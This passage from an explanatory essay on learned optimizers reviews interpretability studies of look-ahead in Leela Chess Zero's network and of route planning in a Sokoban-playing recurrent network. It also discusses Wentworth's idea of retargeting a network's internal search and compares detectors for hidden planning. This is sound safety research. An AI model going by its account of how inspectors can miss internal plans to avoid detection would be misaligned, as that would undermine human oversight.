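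The first commenter thought the argument from subproblems was better, but only for *recurrent* networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. A transformer, the design behind most language models, uses each layer once per pass, so it can't call the same part repeatedly. Despite these objections, the commenter ended up thinking A*-like search was more likely than before.

Another commenter found the definition too broad because it seems to include the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which accepts any data set and returns the best line without comparing alternatives. This commenter would use the word "search" only for procedures that evaluate proposals, a usage closer to the search-based definition.

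Another comment pointed out that the world pushes people and animals towards generality, because they constantly face situations for which they could not have memorized a response. A network trained on one game faces new positions, but never a new kind of goal. Even if Wentworth is right about systems trained on varied tasks, we should not expect a chess network to learn general-purpose search.

Wentworth has also proposed a use for such a search, called "retargeting the search". Researchers would locate the search inside a trained network, work out how the network represents the target, and replace that target with one of their own. The network would then apply its existing planning skill to the new target. In a LessWrong post introducing *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner notes that this requires a "goal slot", a place that holds the objective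 separately from the rest of the network. The proposal applies Flint's idea of retargetability to the inside of a network, and it would fail if the network's objective were entangled with its search.

### Looking ahead in Leela's network

Two studies from 2024 suggested that chess networks might search internally. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to imitate Stockfish's evaluations and compared versions with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The four-layer version solved 40.5% of a set of puzzles and the sixteen-layer version solved 81.3%, though two layers did better than four, and thirty-two did no better than sixteen. Depth might help because the network uses successive layers for successive steps of a search, but a network that evaluates positions without searching may also need several layers.

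*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of Leela Chess Zero's neural network. The complete engine searches, because it normally combines this network with a handwritten Monte Carlo tree search. The paper removes the tree search and studies only the part of the network that gives each legal move a probability, in one pass through 15 layers. This part alone has a Lichess rating above 2600.

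They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network could solve and a weaker one couldn't, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. At every layer, the network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which let the researchers run three tests:

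- They altered the board slightly, ran the network on it, and copied the numbers for a single square into a run on the original board. The square where the player's *next* move would land, h4 in the example, turned out to be unusually important. In layer 10, replacing its numbers cut the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5 on average, which would reduce a 50% chance to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, even the most influential square in each puzzle typically cut the odds by a factor of only 1.7.
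- They found a component that often carries information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero cut the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- They trained a *probe*, a small separate model that reads information from the network's numbers. It identified the landing square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

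These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it in choosing the present one. The researchers call this look-ahead. They reserve "search" for comparing several lines of play, and they did not test whether the network does that. Jenner's post describes how a network could look ahead without searching. It might follow one promising line and fall back on some safe move whenever the line looks bad.

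Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that the network compares lines of play. In 609 positions, the network divided its probability about equally between two first moves. Disturbing the activations for the later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Cruz also detected effects of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the probes predicted the seventh move poorly. These results make it more likely that the network searches, but Cruz could not rule out "sophisticated pattern matching".

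A commenter on Jenner's post explained how learned patterns might produce such results. A knight move to g6 is often strong when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. The network could learn this as one complicated pattern, including the square the rook needs, without working through the moves in order.

The commenter tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning first move. It chose that move in slightly more than half of them. Its estimated chance of winning averaged only about 40% on the problems it solved and 30% on the others, whereas a player who had calculated a forced win would be confident of winning. The network also did no worse on problems with longer checkmates. One of the paper's authors replied that the problems were probably so hard that the network found many of the first moves partly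 by luck, but still expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The commenter accepted that the results were compatible with a mixture of patterns and some look-ahead.

The critic also suggested testing a change of goal directly by briefly retraining the network on *helpmates*, problems in which both sides cooperate to bring about a checkmate. A general look-ahead algorithm should adapt quickly, while patterns for beating an opponent who resists should be much less useful. However, the author expected the network to learn helpmates faster than an untrained one mainly because of its patterns, so learning them quickly would not show whether it has a general look-ahead algorithm.

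### Finding the right move and playing another

Even when the network does look ahead, the result may not decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the network's numbers after each layer straight to its output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

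The earlier tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The later move's square was still unusually important, and probes identified the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. If someone played the correct first move for the network, it gave each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50%, so it had not misjudged the rest of the combination.

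The network usually played a safer move instead. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted its next-to-last layer to put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

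The network won more often after the adjustment, so the adjustment changed how it played without changing its objective, much as a cautious player persuaded to take risks is still trying to win.

These findings also make it less clear whether the network has the explicit objective that the search-based definition requires. Leela's network has a second output that estimates the result of the game. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move the network chose. The network can score positions, but it doesn't consistently choose moves by that score, and none of these studies locates an objective that its look-ahead uses. Jenner suggests in a post that the network could search without representing the aim of winning anywhere, and considers it quite unlikely that the network contains a retargetable search.

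### A clearer plan in Sokoban

The evidence for planning is stronger in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable. The studies use a recurrent design from 2019 that runs the same three layers three times before each move and keeps its memory in a grid that matches the board. Training rewards the network for solving levels, but the network has no built-in search procedure or model of how boxes move.

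In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it time to improve the plan.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the next box will leave it. These readings, drawn on the board as arrows, form routes that grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. If a route turns out to be blocked, the network replaces it. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, the readings predicted what it would do more accurately.

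They also tested whether the routes control behaviour. They built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the player to walk, and 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. The network normally takes the short way. They added numbers to its memory that marked the short way as unused and pointed towards the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success if the network took the long way and solved the level.

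| Layer changed | Player takes the long way | Same, with random changes | Box takes the long way | Same, with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, and 59 of them hold parts of routes. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box or the player on that square will move right. The first values appear next to boxes and targets, and the network's weights then extend them one square at a time, usually straight ahead but sometimes round a corner. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route from a dead end and erase it, so another can form. If two directions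 compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When the researchers erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They also improved the planning by manually strengthening the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, which enabled the network to solve a 40×40 level even though it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

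Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimizers that act as agents exist. They identify the values in the route channels as the network's learned objective, because targets produce positive values, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network uses these values to choose between routes. This is the best evidence so far for a learned optimizer in the search-based sense. But counting the network as one still requires a generous reading of "explicitly represents", because the values rate pieces of a route as it grows, and the researchers did not find a separate part of the network that scores finished plans.

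The learned objective also differs from the one used in training, which deducts 0.1 points for every step. The values in the route channels don't depend on length. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because a shorter route connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two paths. The network's usual play therefore looks like a preference for short routes, which the learned values alone would not predict.

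### Does any of this search work outside its game?

The interventions by Bush and colleagues changed the route but not the goal, since the boxes still had to end up on the targets. Retargeting the search would mean changing the goal and letting the network find a route to it.

The Sokoban network accepts different goals in a limited sense, because every level has a new arrangement of targets. In this respect it resembles Flint's vase-moving robot. But the targets come from the board, and the experiments don't show that anyone could write a different kind of goal into the network, such as trapping every box in a corner.

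The evidence of generalization is also limited to the game the network was trained on. The network can handle larger boards, extra boxes, and walls that appear or disappear while it plays. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, but in a separate network trained on that game. This shows that the same design can learn to plan in two games, but it doesn't show that planning learned in one transfers to the other. Cruz left testing Leela on modified chess rules to future work.

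Language models are much easier to redirect, since a prompt can describe a new game. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the lines of play that language models considered in their written reasoning while playing four-in-a-row. The models looked less far ahead than people do. Depth also explained nothing more about how well they played once breadth, the number of alternatives considered, was accounted for, whereas human skill at the game depends mainly on searching deeper. The method covers only what the models write down, so it would miss internal look-ahead like Leela's. Still, the results suggest that a system can play many games without searching deeply in them, while the Sokoban network plans far ahead in only one.

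### What would a detector find?

Applied to the two game networks, the definitions give different results:

| What the detector looks for | Leela's network without tree search | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably good results | Found | Found |
| Search guided by an explicit objective | Look-ahead found, objective not located | Found, on a generous reading |
| Parts that shorten descriptions of many other systems | Unlikely | Unlikely |
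| A search that accepts many kinds of goal | Not found | Not found |

A detector based on results is the easiest to build, because it only requires observing the network's play. It would also flag the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, whether or not that network searches internally. But it could underestimate a network's ability. On the forgotten puzzles, for example, Leela's network would appear unable to solve positions whose solutions it had already found.

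The search-based definition requires looking inside the network, and the researchers had unusual advantages in doing so. In both games, the network's numbers correspond to squares on a board, so the researchers knew where a plan was likely to be, and they could compare what they found with actual moves. Bush and colleagues still had to guess which concepts the plan would consist of. An inspector who guessed wrong might miss a plan altogether, and would have far less to guide the guess in a network without a board. Finding a search also isn't enough to predict what the network will do if later layers can override the result.

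A description-length detector would probably not flag either network. The Sokoban network makes a player for larger boards easy to describe, since the only change needed is to multiply certain weights by 1.4, but it would do little to shorten descriptions of systems with other objectives. An ordinary program for finding paths on a grid takes only a few dozen lines, so referring to the network's weights would hardly shorten its description. The informal version of the definition, which requires success "for a reason that generalizes", might include the Sokoban network, because extending routes from both ends is useful in many kinds of planning.

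Generality is the right thing to test for if someone wants to retarget a network's search, because that method fails without a place to write in a new goal. But if the aim is an early warning that a network has begun to plan, the same test would miss a network that plans 50 steps ahead for only one task. If a network running a power grid learned to plan that far ahead, its operators would want to know, even if its planning were useless for anything else.
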